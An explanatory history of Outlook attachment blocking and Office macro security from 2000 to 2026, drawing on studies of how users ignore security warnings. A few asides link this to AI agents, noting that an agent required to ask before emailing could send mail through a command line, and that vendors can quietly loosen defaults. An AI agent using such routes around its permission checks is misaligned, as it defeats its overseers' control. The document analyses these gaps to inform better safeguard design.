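In June 2000 the update protected only people who installed it themselves. Outlook 2000 users first had to install Service Release 1, which had caused so many problems that Microsoft had to patch it, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Outlook Patch Available* (2000). Outlook 97 users had to upgrade to Outlook 98. Microsoft had also withdrawn the milder 1999 update for Outlook 98, so those users had to accept all of the new restrictions or none. The people who would go to this trouble were probably not the ones most likely to open an infected attachment.

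At the end of November 2000, Microsoft included the update in Service Pack 2 for Office 2000, so anyone who installed the pack for its bug fixes also got the attachment blocking. Mosher noted that Microsoft's download page said this clearly, but she expected many people to install the pack without reading the page and then be "aghast" at what had happened to their attachments. This is also the best argument for bundling, because the blocking reached people who would never have looked for a security update.

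Outlook 2002, which went on sale in 2001, had the blocking built in. Users could not uninstall it, according to Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* From then on, anyone with a new copy of Outlook was protected without having to do anything. In *I am the only person*, the blogger Anil Dash (2001) called the blocking a "save me from myself" fix and pointed readers to a tool that undid it.

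Older copies of Outlook stayed in use, and they blocked attachments only if their owners downloaded an update. According to Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*, written after the release of Outlook 2003, this applied to Outlook 97, 98 and 2000, while the two newest versions blocked attachments by default. By then the latest service packs blocked 71 file types. The article calls attachment blocking one of the most effective deterrents to email viruses but gives no measurements to support this.

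### What later worms did instead

Email worms kept spreading after the blocking began. The annual totals from Computer Economics fell from $17.1 billion in 2000 to $11.1 billion in 2002, then rose to an estimated $12.5 billion in 2003. These totals share the weaknesses of the firm's ILOVEYOU figures and include worms that did not use email, so they are weak evidence of whether the blocking worked. The methods the later worms used are better evidence.

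The object model guard covered only programs that went through Outlook, but a program can send email without Outlook. In August 2002, Microsoft's *Microsoft Outlook 2002 Developer Security Overview* (Cornell, 2002) suggested that developers who wanted to send mail without triggering the guard could use a different component, which came with Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Mydoom, a worm that appeared in January 2004, had its own code for sending mail and collected addresses by searching files on the victim's disk. It did not need Outlook, so the user saw no prompt. An AI agent that must ask before using its email tool, but can run any program from a command line, could likewise send email without asking.

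SC Magazine reports that Computer Economics put the damage from Mydoom at over $4 billion, second only to ILOVEYOU. It also cites an estimate of 500,000 infected PCs. A 2004 post to the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG gives a figure of $22.6 billion from mi2g, a firm it describes as well known but "not necessarily well respected".

Mydoom also had to persuade people to open an attachment. Outlook blocked the worm when it arrived as a bare .exe or .scr file, but it often came inside a .zip file. Slipstick Systems described a "rash" of viruses that used .zip files to get past antivirus filters and Outlook's block. It suggested that users add .zip to the save-first list, as Microsoft had done in the May 2000 test version.

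## 2000 to 2021: Why asking the user did not stop macro malware

Outlook's attachment blocking did not cover Office documents, so anyone who received a malicious one still depended on Office's macro settings for protection. Microsoft tightened those settings in Office 2000 and Office XP, then loosened them in Office 2007. From then until 2022, most users could run the macros in a stranger's document by clicking through a prompt.

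### High, Medium and Low

Office 2000 introduced three security levels for macros, which relied on digital signatures. A signature identifies a macro's publisher and shows whether anyone has altered the macro since it was signed. As O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* explains, Office automatically trusted signed macros only if the user or an administrator had already chosen to trust their author. The table shows what each level did, according to Microsoft's notes for Office XP developers and its documentation for Office 2003.

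| Level | Signed, trusted publisher | Signed, unknown publisher | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Runs | Office asks the user | Does not run |
| Medium | Runs | Office asks the user | Office asks the user |
| Low | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Dormann (2016), in the CERT/CC post *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compares what users saw in successive versions of Office. The Office 2000 message had an OK button, which opened the document with its macros disabled, and a Help button. To run the macros, a user had to lower the security level from High and reopen the document. *How to Design Security Warning Messages to Protect Users* criticises a similar message in Excel 2003 as too long and technical. But a user who clicked OK without reading the message still didn't run the macros.

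Sources disagree about who had this protection in Office 2000. O'Reilly lists the default as High, while Better Solutions' *Excel 2003 Macro Security* lists it as Medium. Both may be right, since each program had its own level and Better Solutions was writing about Excel. In Office XP, Microsoft made High the default for all programs.

The High level also stopped macros that people needed. Many add-ins from other companies were unsigned, and according to Cadzow's *Microsoft Office* (2007), a note by an IT firm, they did not work unless the user lowered the level. Microsoft's *Macros Are Disabled or You Are Prompted to Disable Macros* advised Word 2000 users to ask the supplier for a signed version. Lowering the level to Medium was quicker, but Office then asked about every unsigned macro, including those in criminals' documents. Administrators could lock the level, as Microsoft's *Using Signed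 Office VBA Projects* explains, but only on computers they managed.

### The yellow bar

Office 2007 introduced separate file types for documents with and without macros, such as .docx for Word files that cannot hold macros and .docm for those that can. *That didn’t last!* (Ducklin, 2022) lists this kind of separation among Microsoft's improvements, because security software no longer had to search every document for code. However, Office still opened older .doc files, whose names did not show whether they contained macros.

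In the same version Microsoft changed the default to "Disable all macros with notification". The notification let the user turn on any macro, even an unsigned one that the High level would have blocked unless the user worked around it. *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues, 2021) describes the change as a downgrade that again made it easy to enable a macro virus by accident.

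The notification was a bar above the document instead of a box in front of it. In Office 2007, the bar had an Options button that opened a window explaining the risk. To run the macros, the user had to select "Enable this content" in that window and click OK. Dormann, a security specialist, thought this design reasonable. Office 2010 put a single "Enable Content" button on the bar itself and hid the explanation behind a link, the words "Macros have been disabled". Dormann noticed the link only in the late stages of preparing a post about the bar.

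### Protected View

Office 2010 also introduced Protected View. According to Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*, Protected View opens a document in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the user can read the text but macros and other active content cannot run. Word, Excel and PowerPoint use it for files from the internet and other places that might be unsafe. This was a better approach because a bookkeeper who only wants to read an invoice can do so without having to decide whether to enable macros.

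To change the document, the user has to leave Protected View by clicking "Enable Editing" on a yellow bar. If the document contains macros, a second yellow bar then appears with an "Enable Content" button. The two bars look almost the same, although ordinary work often requires the first click and seldom requires the second. Protected View also displays the sender's text, which can include instructions for leaving it.

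### "Enable Content"

Macro malware had become rare by the time Protected View appeared. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) argues that online crime became a business after 2000, and that VBA was poorly suited to recording keystrokes or stealing card numbers. In the early 2010s, criminals found a use for VBA again. Most people had learned not to run programs that came by email, but they still opened documents. A short macro could download a malicious program from the criminal's server and start it.

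Macros were also reliable because they use functions that Office provides on purpose. Dormann wrote a one-line macro that made Word start the Windows calculator, and a criminal's macro could start malware in the same way. By contrast, an attack that exploits a programming error may work only on certain versions of Windows and Office, and it stops working once the user installs a patch.

By 2016 several large criminal operations depended on such documents. Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* names Dridex, which stole online banking details, and Locky, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Emotet, which installed other malware on infected computers, had used macros since 2014. Gutfleisch and colleagues note that US and German authorities classed Emotet as the world's most dangerous malware. In March 2016 Microsoft reported that 98% of the Office-targeted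 threats in its data from business customers used macros. The figure counts detections, so it does not show how many people ran the macros.

Users still had to click to run a macro, and attackers put instructions for doing so in the documents. Some wrote that the text was damaged or protected and would appear only after the reader pressed "Enable Content". Ducklin describes documents with an arrow pointing to the button. KnowBe4, which sells security training, collected more than three dozen of these screens within a year and thought an untrained user could easily mistake them for part of Office. The bar no longer explained what macros could do, so the only explanation on the screen came from the attacker.

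Check Point Research jokingly calls the method "CVE-0", after the numbering system for known software flaws, because no patch could fix it. From 2015 it ran a project to detect the screens automatically and found hundreds of thousands of malicious documents, most of them for Emotet. When discovered, many got past every antivirus program on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of such programs. Some criminals altered the pictures slightly so that people could still read the instructions but text-recognition software could not.

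In a 2015 report quoted in CyberCureMe's *Now Microsoft Office 2016 can block macro malware attacks*, Microsoft described users as "so accustomed to clicking" the bar that they felt able to judge the risk themselves.

### An optional block

In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting for Office 2016 called "Block macros from running in Office files from the Internet". It relied on the Mark of the Web and applied to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. If a user left Protected View in a file with macros, Office reported that the company's administrator had disabled the macros. According to CIO's *Microsoft adds macros lockdown feature in Office 2016*, the user could not override the block.

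The setting let companies keep using their own macros. These still ran in files that employees opened from their own OneDrive folder or their organisation's SharePoint site, and administrators could have Windows treat other locations as trusted. Microsoft's *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016) reports that business customers' main request was to have the setting in Office 2013 as well, and Microsoft added it that September.

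But the setting was off until an administrator turned it on through Group Policy, the Windows system for managing many computers at once. Companies whose administrators didn't hear of it, or feared breaking something, kept the "Enable Content" button, as did small firms without an administrator and people at home. Check Point Research gives the example of a 17-year-old with a free antivirus program and no security department. She could not rely on the antivirus to recognise a new malicious document, and the bar above the document had a button to run the macro.

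### Browser warnings and habituation

Many security specialists believed that people ignore warnings whatever they look like. Akhawe and Felt tested this in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share with Mozilla or Google. They measured how often users continued to the website after a browser warning, using more than 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013.

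| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site distributes malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site is a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify a secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded most of these warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, whereas a badly configured website could trigger an SSL warning when there was no attack. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which SSL warnings were false alarms, so some of the users who continued may have been right to. Chrome repeated the SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, which probably explains part of the gap between the two browsers. The macro prompt was more like the SSL warning, because it appeared for harmless macros from colleagues as well as for malicious ones.

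Click times suggest that people think less about warnings they see often. Chrome users continued past the most common SSL error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks took less than 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they continued 57% of the time, and half of those clicks took up to 2.7 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so the hidden explanation in Office probably reached very few people.

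Extra clicks deterred fewer people than Akhawe and Felt expected. Getting past a malware or phishing warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users did it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary, unless the process becomes difficult enough to stop them. This matters for any default that blocks an action but lets the user override the block.

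In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. They asked students to install and rank three Android apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or recording through the microphone at any time.

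The analysis covers 102 students, who saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused only 55%. Ignorance does not explain the fall, because they knew the rule, but they may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke it. Their responses recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings. An AI agent that asks before each action can easily show more than five prompts in a single task.

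Attention can fade much sooner than that. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report brain scans showing that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

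### What people did with macro prompts

Gutfleisch and colleagues knew of no earlier published study of how users respond to Office's macro warnings, although the yellow bar had been in use since 2007. They asked 36 people in Germany to work through 14 emails as the assistant to a company executive, and told them the study was testing the speed of an Outlook plugin. Some of the emails were phishing. Many had attachments with macros, but no task required enabling macros.

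Twenty-three of the 36 participants (64%) enabled macros at least once, and 17 (47%) did so in a document from a phishing email. Nearly all had noticed the bars, but 26 saw no risk in the macro warning or didn't understand it, 13 thought they had to click both bars to see the whole document, and 11 said they had clicked out of habit. One participant said of the second bar, "It's more like a request." Nobody clicked the warning for more information. People who rated their computer skills highly enabled macros about as often as the rest.

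Gutfleisch and colleagues blame the design. Participants often had to click "Enable Editing" to leave Protected View and do their work, and then saw a nearly identical bar that they should have ignored. Protected View was meant to protect people without asking them anything, but clicking through it so often had trained them to click the button that ran the macros.

The study was small, and the researchers recruited the participants through friends and relatives. People may also take more risks on a computer that isn't theirs. On the other hand, the participants were young and mostly well educated, and their instructions mentioned a recent security breach at the company, which should have made them more careful than usual.

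*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a much larger experiment in a real workplace. A company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Some linked to a website that asked for a password, and others had an attachment with macros. A quarter of the employees made a dangerous mistake at least once, such as entering a password or enabling macros. The company showed half of the employees a training page after each such mistake. That half made 2,730 mistakes in total, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

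### Better warnings

Warnings did help in the same experiment. Outlook warned two thirds of the employees that the fake emails looked suspicious. The third without a notice made 2,994 mistakes, the third with a short notice made 998, and the third with a detailed notice made 893, which was not significantly better than the short one. The researchers put the notices only on the fake phishing emails, so there were no false alarms, but a real filter would be less accurate.

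Each group received about 39,000 emails, so the short notice reduced the failure rate from about 7.6% to 2.5%. If a criminal sends one such email to each of 1,000 employees, about 76 will fall for it without the notice and 25 with it. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the criminal may need to fool only one employee to get into the company's network.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. Google shortened the text, removed the technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After the release, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The design made people safer even though, in surveys, they understood the new text hardly better than the old. In Office 2010, by contrast, the only prominent button was the unsafe one.

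Felt and colleagues also report that hiding the unsafe choice behind extra steps makes 2% to 15% more people heed a warning, depending on how complicated the steps are. This result is more encouraging than Akhawe and Felt's comparison of the two browsers, which differed in many other ways.

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation. In the app experiment, students whose screens varied in colour, symbols and animation still refused 76% of the forbidden apps after three weeks, compared with 55% for students who saw a fixed design. In *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) had already built dialogs that kept changing the kind of answer they required and made users wait before answering. *Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, tested dialogs that briefly held back a dangerous option to direct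 attention to the important text. Microsoft could have drawn on much of this work before 2016, but the Office 2019 prompts that Gutfleisch and colleagues tested were still two yellow bars.

### Why Microsoft kept asking

The most common explanation is that businesses depended on macros. This is plausible, and the trouble with unsigned add-ins in the early 2000s supports it, but the sources that give it offer no figures. Ducklin inferred it from Microsoft's temporary retreat in 2022. ITE8's *Office Macros*, a guide for organisations, rates the business impact of disabling all macros as "high" and the security benefit of letting users decide as "low", without measuring either. To illustrate a point, Dormann described a hypothetical organisation of 10,000 people in which ten need macros. If real companies were similar, Microsoft could have blocked macros for almost everyone with little disruption.

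Signatures might have let businesses keep their macros under a stricter default. A company can sign its own macros, but as Gutfleisch and colleagues point out, it may not be able to persuade its customers and suppliers to sign theirs. ITE8 rates this approach as difficult to implement. Dormann adds that attackers may get hold of a trusted signing key.

The loosening in 2007, by contrast, probably happened because the danger seemed to have passed. Cadzow wrote that year that macro viruses were "not a big threat" and that antivirus programs detected them easily. Dormann presumes that Microsoft replaced the old dialogs because people were tired of them. Both explanations fit the timing, but neither comes from Microsoft.

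Gutfleisch and colleagues raise the possibility that Microsoft and its customers may have each left the problem to the other. Microsoft could have assumed that its customers checked and signed their macros and trained their staff, while the customers could have assumed that Microsoft, which had its own usability laboratories, had tested its warnings. This would help explain why the prompt went unstudied for so long.

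Users' dependence on macros is a weaker reason for leaving the 2016 block off by default. Administrators at large companies could have turned it off through Group Policy as easily as they could turn it on, and home users probably had little need for macros from the internet. A default block would have most hurt small businesses that exchanged macros with customers or suppliers and had nobody to change the setting.

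## 2021 to 2022: Microsoft blocks internet macros, retreats and returns

Microsoft first tried a stricter default on an older kind of macro. Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros date from 1992, a year before VBA, and consist of commands in spreadsheet cells. According to Redmondmag's *Excel Subscriptions Getting XLM Macro Blocking by Default* (2022), Microsoft warned in March 2021 that criminals were using XLM macros to spread the ZLoader malware. That July, it added a checkbox for turning them off without affecting VBA macros. ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default* reports that in October Microsoft emailed customers that it planned to turn XLM macros off by default.

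In January 2022 Microsoft announced that it had disabled Excel 4.0 macros by default. The first customers to get updates had been receiving the new default since October 2021, and the last would receive it in July 2022. Administrators could still turn the macros back on. This was probably an easier step than blocking VBA macros, which would affect far more people, because anyone who wanted to automate a spreadsheet had been able to use VBA instead for nearly thirty years.

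### The announcement of 7 February 2022

Microsoft announced that block in *Helping users stay safe* (2022), a post by Kellie Eickmeyer, one of its program managers. Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default, but only on Windows. Preview users would get the change in April and other Microsoft 365 subscribers later. Microsoft also planned to extend it to Office 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2021 but gave no date.

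Security researchers had asked for this change for years, according to The Record's *Microsoft to block internet macros by default in five Office applications* (2022). Microsoft had offered administrators the same block since 2016, and Hani Saliba, an engineering director quoted in Microsoft's post, said that many customers had turned it on. Now it would be on by default for everyone. Instead of asking users whether to run internet macros, Office would block them but leave a way around the block. Tristan Davis, a program manager, said the company wanted to make it harder to trick people into running malicious code while keeping a path for legitimate macros.

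### How Windows marks a file

The block depends on the Mark of the Web. When someone downloads a file or receives it by email from outside, Windows attaches a small record to it, separate from the document's contents. The record includes a number for the zone the file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, a guide for administrators, lists the zones:

| Number | Zone |
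|---|---|
| 0 | The computer itself |
| 1 | Local intranet, meaning the organisation's own network |
| 2 | Trusted sites |
| 3 | Internet |
| 4 | Restricted sites |

By default, Windows marks only files from the Internet and Restricted sites zones (3 and 4). If a file is marked as zone 2, Trusted sites, Office does not apply the new block to it.

Whether a file has the mark depends on the disk's format and the software that saves the file. Only disks in Microsoft's NTFS format can store the mark, so a file on a disk in the older FAT32 format has none. A file that OneDrive's sync program copies to the computer has no mark either, though the same file may get one if the user downloads it through a browser.

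For email, Outlook decides whether an attachment came from inside the organisation. A customer who tested this wrote in the comments under Microsoft's post that attachments from a colleague arrived without the mark, but got one if the customer forwarded the email out of the company and back in. Both results fit this rule, but some colleagues on the same email system received the same attachments with the mark. A Microsoft employee replied that Outlook might have additional settings for what counted as internal, and promised to ask.

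### The order of checks

When a user opens a marked file that contains macros, Office goes through a series of checks and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. **Location.** If the file is in a trusted location, a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted, the macros run.
2. **Signature.** If the macros have a valid digital signature and the computer's list of trusted publishers includes the signer, they run.
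3. **Policy.** If an administrator has set a policy for such macros, Office follows it, whether it allows them or blocks them.
4. **Earlier permission.** If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the new default arrived, the macros run.
5. **The new default.** Otherwise Office blocks the macros and shows a red bar headed "Security Risk".

In versions of Office without a subscription, the fourth check comes before the third. Only the last step was new in 2022. Before then, Office showed the yellow bar with the "Enable Content" button at that step.

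Because the first two checks come before the policy, even an administrator's block does not stop macros in a trusted folder or from a trusted publisher. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to use trusted locations sparingly. It also warns that trusting a publisher allows every macro signed with the same certificate to run, and can affect Windows software other than Office.

### One emailed spreadsheet

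Suppose a supplier emails the bookkeeper at the small firm an order form every month, as an Excel file with a macro that adds up the prices. The email comes from outside, so the attachment gets a mark with the number 3. Excel opens the file in Protected View, and she clicks "Enable Editing" to fill it in.

Excel now runs its checks and blocks the macro. The file isn't in a trusted location, and the supplier has never signed its macros. The firm has set no policy, and may be unable to if it uses Microsoft 365 Apps for business, the edition for smaller companies, which does not support these policies. She clicked "Enable Content" on last month's form, but that permission covered only that file.

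The red bar has no button to run the macro, only one labelled "Learn More". To use the form, she has to save it to her disk, find it in File Explorer, right-click it, choose Properties, tick "Unblock" and confirm, which removes the mark. According to the University of Michigan's *Unblocking Excel Spreadsheets With Macros*, she then has to reopen the file and click "Enable Content" on the old yellow bar.

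Each check would have given the same result for a criminal's fake invoice, because none of them examines what the macro does. The supplier could spare her the trouble by signing the macro, but she would still have to add the supplier to her trusted publishers.

Files without the mark, such as a colleague's spreadsheet from the firm's shared OneDrive folder, still opened with the yellow bar, which let the user choose whether to enable macros.

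### Why the missing button mattered

Before the change, a criminal only had to persuade the victim to click "Enable Content". Without that button, the criminal has to talk the victim through saving the file, leaving Office, and changing a setting in a window that most people have probably never opened. Some victims will still do it. But Felt and colleagues had found that fewer people bypass browser warnings when doing so is more complicated, and each step gives the victim another chance to wonder why opening an invoice takes so much work.

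The new bar also gave users an explanation that did not come from the attacker. Its "Learn More" button leads to Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, which tells people who aren't sure what a file's macros do that they should probably just delete the file. The same article explains how to unblock a file, for anyone who has a reason to.

### What stopped working

The preview, Version 2203, began to reach users on 12 April. The change then moved to the Current Channel, the standard update stream for Microsoft 365 subscribers. On 17 June, Microsoft reminded administrators that this stage would "soon" be complete, according to a copy of the message at cloudscout.one (2022). By then, people were finding that their own files no longer worked.

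Many of the problems involved files on an office server. A user on Microsoft's community site had written a macro that let co-workers easily update a stock list, and had put it on the company's server. After an update, the red bar appeared. The file's properties had no "Unblock" box, and Excel would not accept the server's numerical address as a trusted location. On Microsoft's support forum (2022), another user got Excel to accept the server by entering its name instead, but Excel still blocked the macro. A third user, Laura, had worked in the same documents for months and now could not do any of the work for an approaching deadline.

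These were false alarms about where a file had come from. Office blocks macros in a file opened from a network share through the server's IP address, even if the server is in the same building. An administrator or user can prevent this by listing the server as a trusted site or part of the local intranet. The "Unblock" box is often missing for such files, and ticking it has no effect if the share counts as part of the internet zone.

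Companies that send macros to their customers had a different problem. On 30 June, *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (akountourides, 2022) described a company whose web application produces reports as Word files. Macros in each report copy a number everywhere else it appears and add a tab for uploading the edited document to the application. The company had signed its macros, so each client only had to add the company as a trusted publisher.

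Three of the company's staff tried this, and each hit a different problem that Microsoft's instructions did not cover. A Microsoft support agent could not solve one of these problems, and finding a workaround took hours. Under the old default, clients had simply clicked "Enable Content".

The post proposed that Microsoft offer a way to add a trusted publisher for a whole organisation at once, keep its own list of approved publishers, or bring back the one-click button for signed macros only. Microsoft's guide for administrators now recommends the first option, distributing a publisher's certificate to all users. The third would have been the most convenient, but it would also have restored the button for macros signed by any criminal with a valid certificate.

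### The withdrawal

Microsoft removed the block from the Current Channel before telling customers. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Rolls Back Blocking Office VBA Macros By Default* dates the reversal to 30 June.

The news came out on 6 July because Vince Hardwick, whose company sells a toolkit that uses macros, was making a video to show customers the new red bar. BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022) reprints his account. He made a small Excel file with a macro, uploaded it to cloud storage, deleted his own copy and downloaded it again. The file had the mark, and he hadn't signed the macro or saved the file in a trusted location, but Excel still showed the old yellow bar. He tried again through SharePoint, by email, and with a file that came from a source he trusted and that his copy of Office had never opened. Excel blocked none of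 them. He wondered whether Microsoft's antivirus program was overruling the block, and asked under the February post whether Microsoft had withdrawn the change.

Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied within nine minutes, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocks without telling customers* (2022). She wrote that a rollback had started "based on feedback received" and apologised that it had begun before the announcement, as No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) records. Administrators got a message the next day. On 8 July Microsoft added a note to the February post calling the rollback temporary.

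The withdrawal did not affect organisations that had turned on the 2016 policy. Other organisations on the Current Channel went back to the one-click button for enabling macros, and had little reason to notice unless they ran a test like Hardwick's. Office updates itself, so Microsoft could remove the block as easily as it had added it. The vendor of an AI agent can also loosen a default without drawing attention to the change.

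The reversal dismayed security researchers. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, credited the Office team for trying and called the block "the single most impactful change Microsoft could have made" to a real security problem, according to Security Boulevard's *STUPID Microsoft U-Turn* (2022). The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* (2022) reports that he had said in February that about a quarter of ransomware intrusions began with macros. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had lost count of the campaigns she had seen use macros against civil society organisations. Shane Huntley of Google's Threat Analysis Group thought blocking macros would do far more good than all the blog posts about threats, according to Sims's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns*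 (2022).

Hardwick was angry for another reason. His company had been rushing since mid-June to buy a certificate and sign its macros, and had just finished when Microsoft withdrew the change. The next commenter welcomed the withdrawal, writing that the Mark of the Web was for "advanced teams" and that small and medium-sized businesses would "implode" if Microsoft went ahead with the block in its current form.

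### What Microsoft said and what others guessed

Microsoft said very little about its reasons. It told administrators that it was acting on feedback and working on improvements, and its 8 July note mentioned changes "to enhance usability". When a reporter asked for details, a spokesperson said the company had nothing more to share. On 22 July, two days after Microsoft announced that the block would return, ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) still found "surprisingly little information" about why any of it had happened.

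Others guessed at the reason, most often that large customers had complained. Susan Bradley, who writes about Microsoft's updates, suggested this in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft, don't give up on this please!* (2022), where she pleaded with the company to keep the default. Anonymous commenters imagined a billion-dollar company threatening to cancel its subscriptions. Sophos' *Remember 1999?* inferred more cautiously that too many companies relied on macros from risky sources and weren't yet willing to change how they worked.

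Office Watch doubted that large customers were the cause, because their administrators could have switched the block off through Group Policy. It suggested instead, as an explicit guess, that the feature had a major bug. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't favour a bug over other explanations. The public complaints came largely from people who could not unblock a file, and from small suppliers whose customers couldn't. Many of them had no administrator, and the smaller-business edition of Microsoft 365 had no policies for an administrator to use. HKCERT's *Microsoft says decision to unblock Office macros is temporary* likewise reports that customers could not find the "Unblock" control, and that some administrators feared users would have to unblock files several times a day.

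Microsoft's stated reason, usability, is therefore plausible. But Microsoft did not publish the feedback it received, so the public complaints may not be the ones that persuaded it.

### The return

On 20 July Microsoft announced it was resuming the rollout, and the block began returning to the Current Channel on 27 July with Version 2206. The only improvements Microsoft mentioned were to its instructions. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* (2022) estimates that the guide for administrators had grown by about a thousand words, mostly a table of ways to allow macros in different situations. The rules for blocking macros appear to have stayed the same. Microsoft might therefore have avoided much of the trouble by publishing this guidance in February.

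For SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft suggested that people use "Open in Desktop App", which opens the file without a mark, or that administrators add the organisation's SharePoint address to the trusted sites. For network shares, administrators could add the server to the trusted sites or the local intranet.

Anyone who can save a file to an exempted location can get a macro past the block, so Microsoft told administrators to control who has that access. Listing a trusted site also gives it extra privileges unrelated to Office. Wolfe (2022), who develops software for Access, suspected in *Timeline for VBA Macros Blocked by Default in Microsoft Office* that many users would make their Downloads folder a trusted location. Macros in downloaded files would then run without even the old yellow bar, leaving those users less protected than before the change. Wolfe gave no figures on how many people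 did this.

Complaints continued after Microsoft restored the block. A firm that creates Excel reports commented under Microsoft's post that its clients contacted it about the block every day. Another customer asked for a list of trusted senders in Outlook so that accountants could keep emailing each other files with macros. A company that sells a financial model had bought a signing certificate to reassure its clients' IT departments, then worried about reports of a flaw in Office signatures.

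This time Microsoft did not withdraw the block. The table compares the schedule it published before the earlier withdrawal, as reported by The Stack, with the dates in Microsoft's guide.

| Update channel | Original date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Current Channel | 6 June 2022 | 27 July 2022 |
| Monthly Enterprise Channel | July 2022 | 11 October 2022 |
| Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel (Preview) | September 2022 | 11 October 2022 |
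| Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel | January 2023 | 10 January 2023 |

The retreat delayed the block by about seven weeks for ordinary subscribers but did not delay it for companies on the slowest update channel. Microsoft extended the block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024, but not to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

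## 2022 to 2026: What blocking achieved and how attackers adapted

Criminals began to abandon macros before most of Microsoft's customers had the new default. Four companies that sell security products published figures on the change, and each counted something different. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counts campaigns, which are batches of malicious emails that the company's researchers examined and grouped. IBM (2024) counts spam emails. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* counts the files that Sophos' products detected. HP, whose software isolates risky files on customers' computers, publishes each file type's share of the malware it catches. eSecurity Planet reports HP's figures for 2022, and Keypoint Intelligence reports those for late 2025.

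| Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | October 2021 to June 2022 | Campaigns with macro attachments down about 66%; campaigns with container files or Windows shortcuts up nearly 175% |
| Wixey | April to September 2022 | Detections of common Office formats falling; disk images rising, with a peak in July |
| IBM | 2023 compared with 2022 | Spam with VBA macro documents down 93% |
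| HP | July to September 2022 | Archives 44% of malware, Office files 32% |
| HP | October to December 2025 | Scripts and programs 38%, archives 36%, Office documents 11%, spreadsheets 4% |

A container file, such as a .zip archive or an .iso disk image, holds other files. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with the older Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros. Almost six months into 2023, macros had "barely made an appearance", according to Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023).

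The companies have different customers and methods, so their agreement is good evidence that macro attacks became rare. It is weaker evidence that the block caused the decline, and weaker still that fewer people were harmed.

### A fall that began too early

The 66% drop Proofpoint reported covers a period that ended in June 2022, when the VBA block had only just reached ordinary subscribers. Microsoft soon withdrew the block for a few weeks, and companies on slower update channels got it months later. So the block can't have stopped many of the attacks that disappeared from Proofpoint's count.

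The earlier change to XLM (Excel 4.0) macros, which began reaching customers in October 2021, may explain some of the fall. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warned in June 2022 that criminals were switching to disk images, shortcuts and web-page attachments, and its *Changing Criminal Tactics in Response to Microsoft’s Blocking of Internet Macros* (2022) calls this "almost certainly" a response to the disabling of Excel 4.0 macros. Proofpoint also credits the February announcement about VBA, which gave groups that relied on macros a reason to try other methods before the block took effect. Microsoft declined to comment on the decrease when The Record asked about it for *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022).

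A single group can also shift these totals. The number of XLM campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet sent more of them, and Emotet's activity fell in April. Emotet and one other group were using macro spam in March 2023, but IBM saw almost none after late that month. With so few senders left, one group stopping could account for much of a yearly percentage change.

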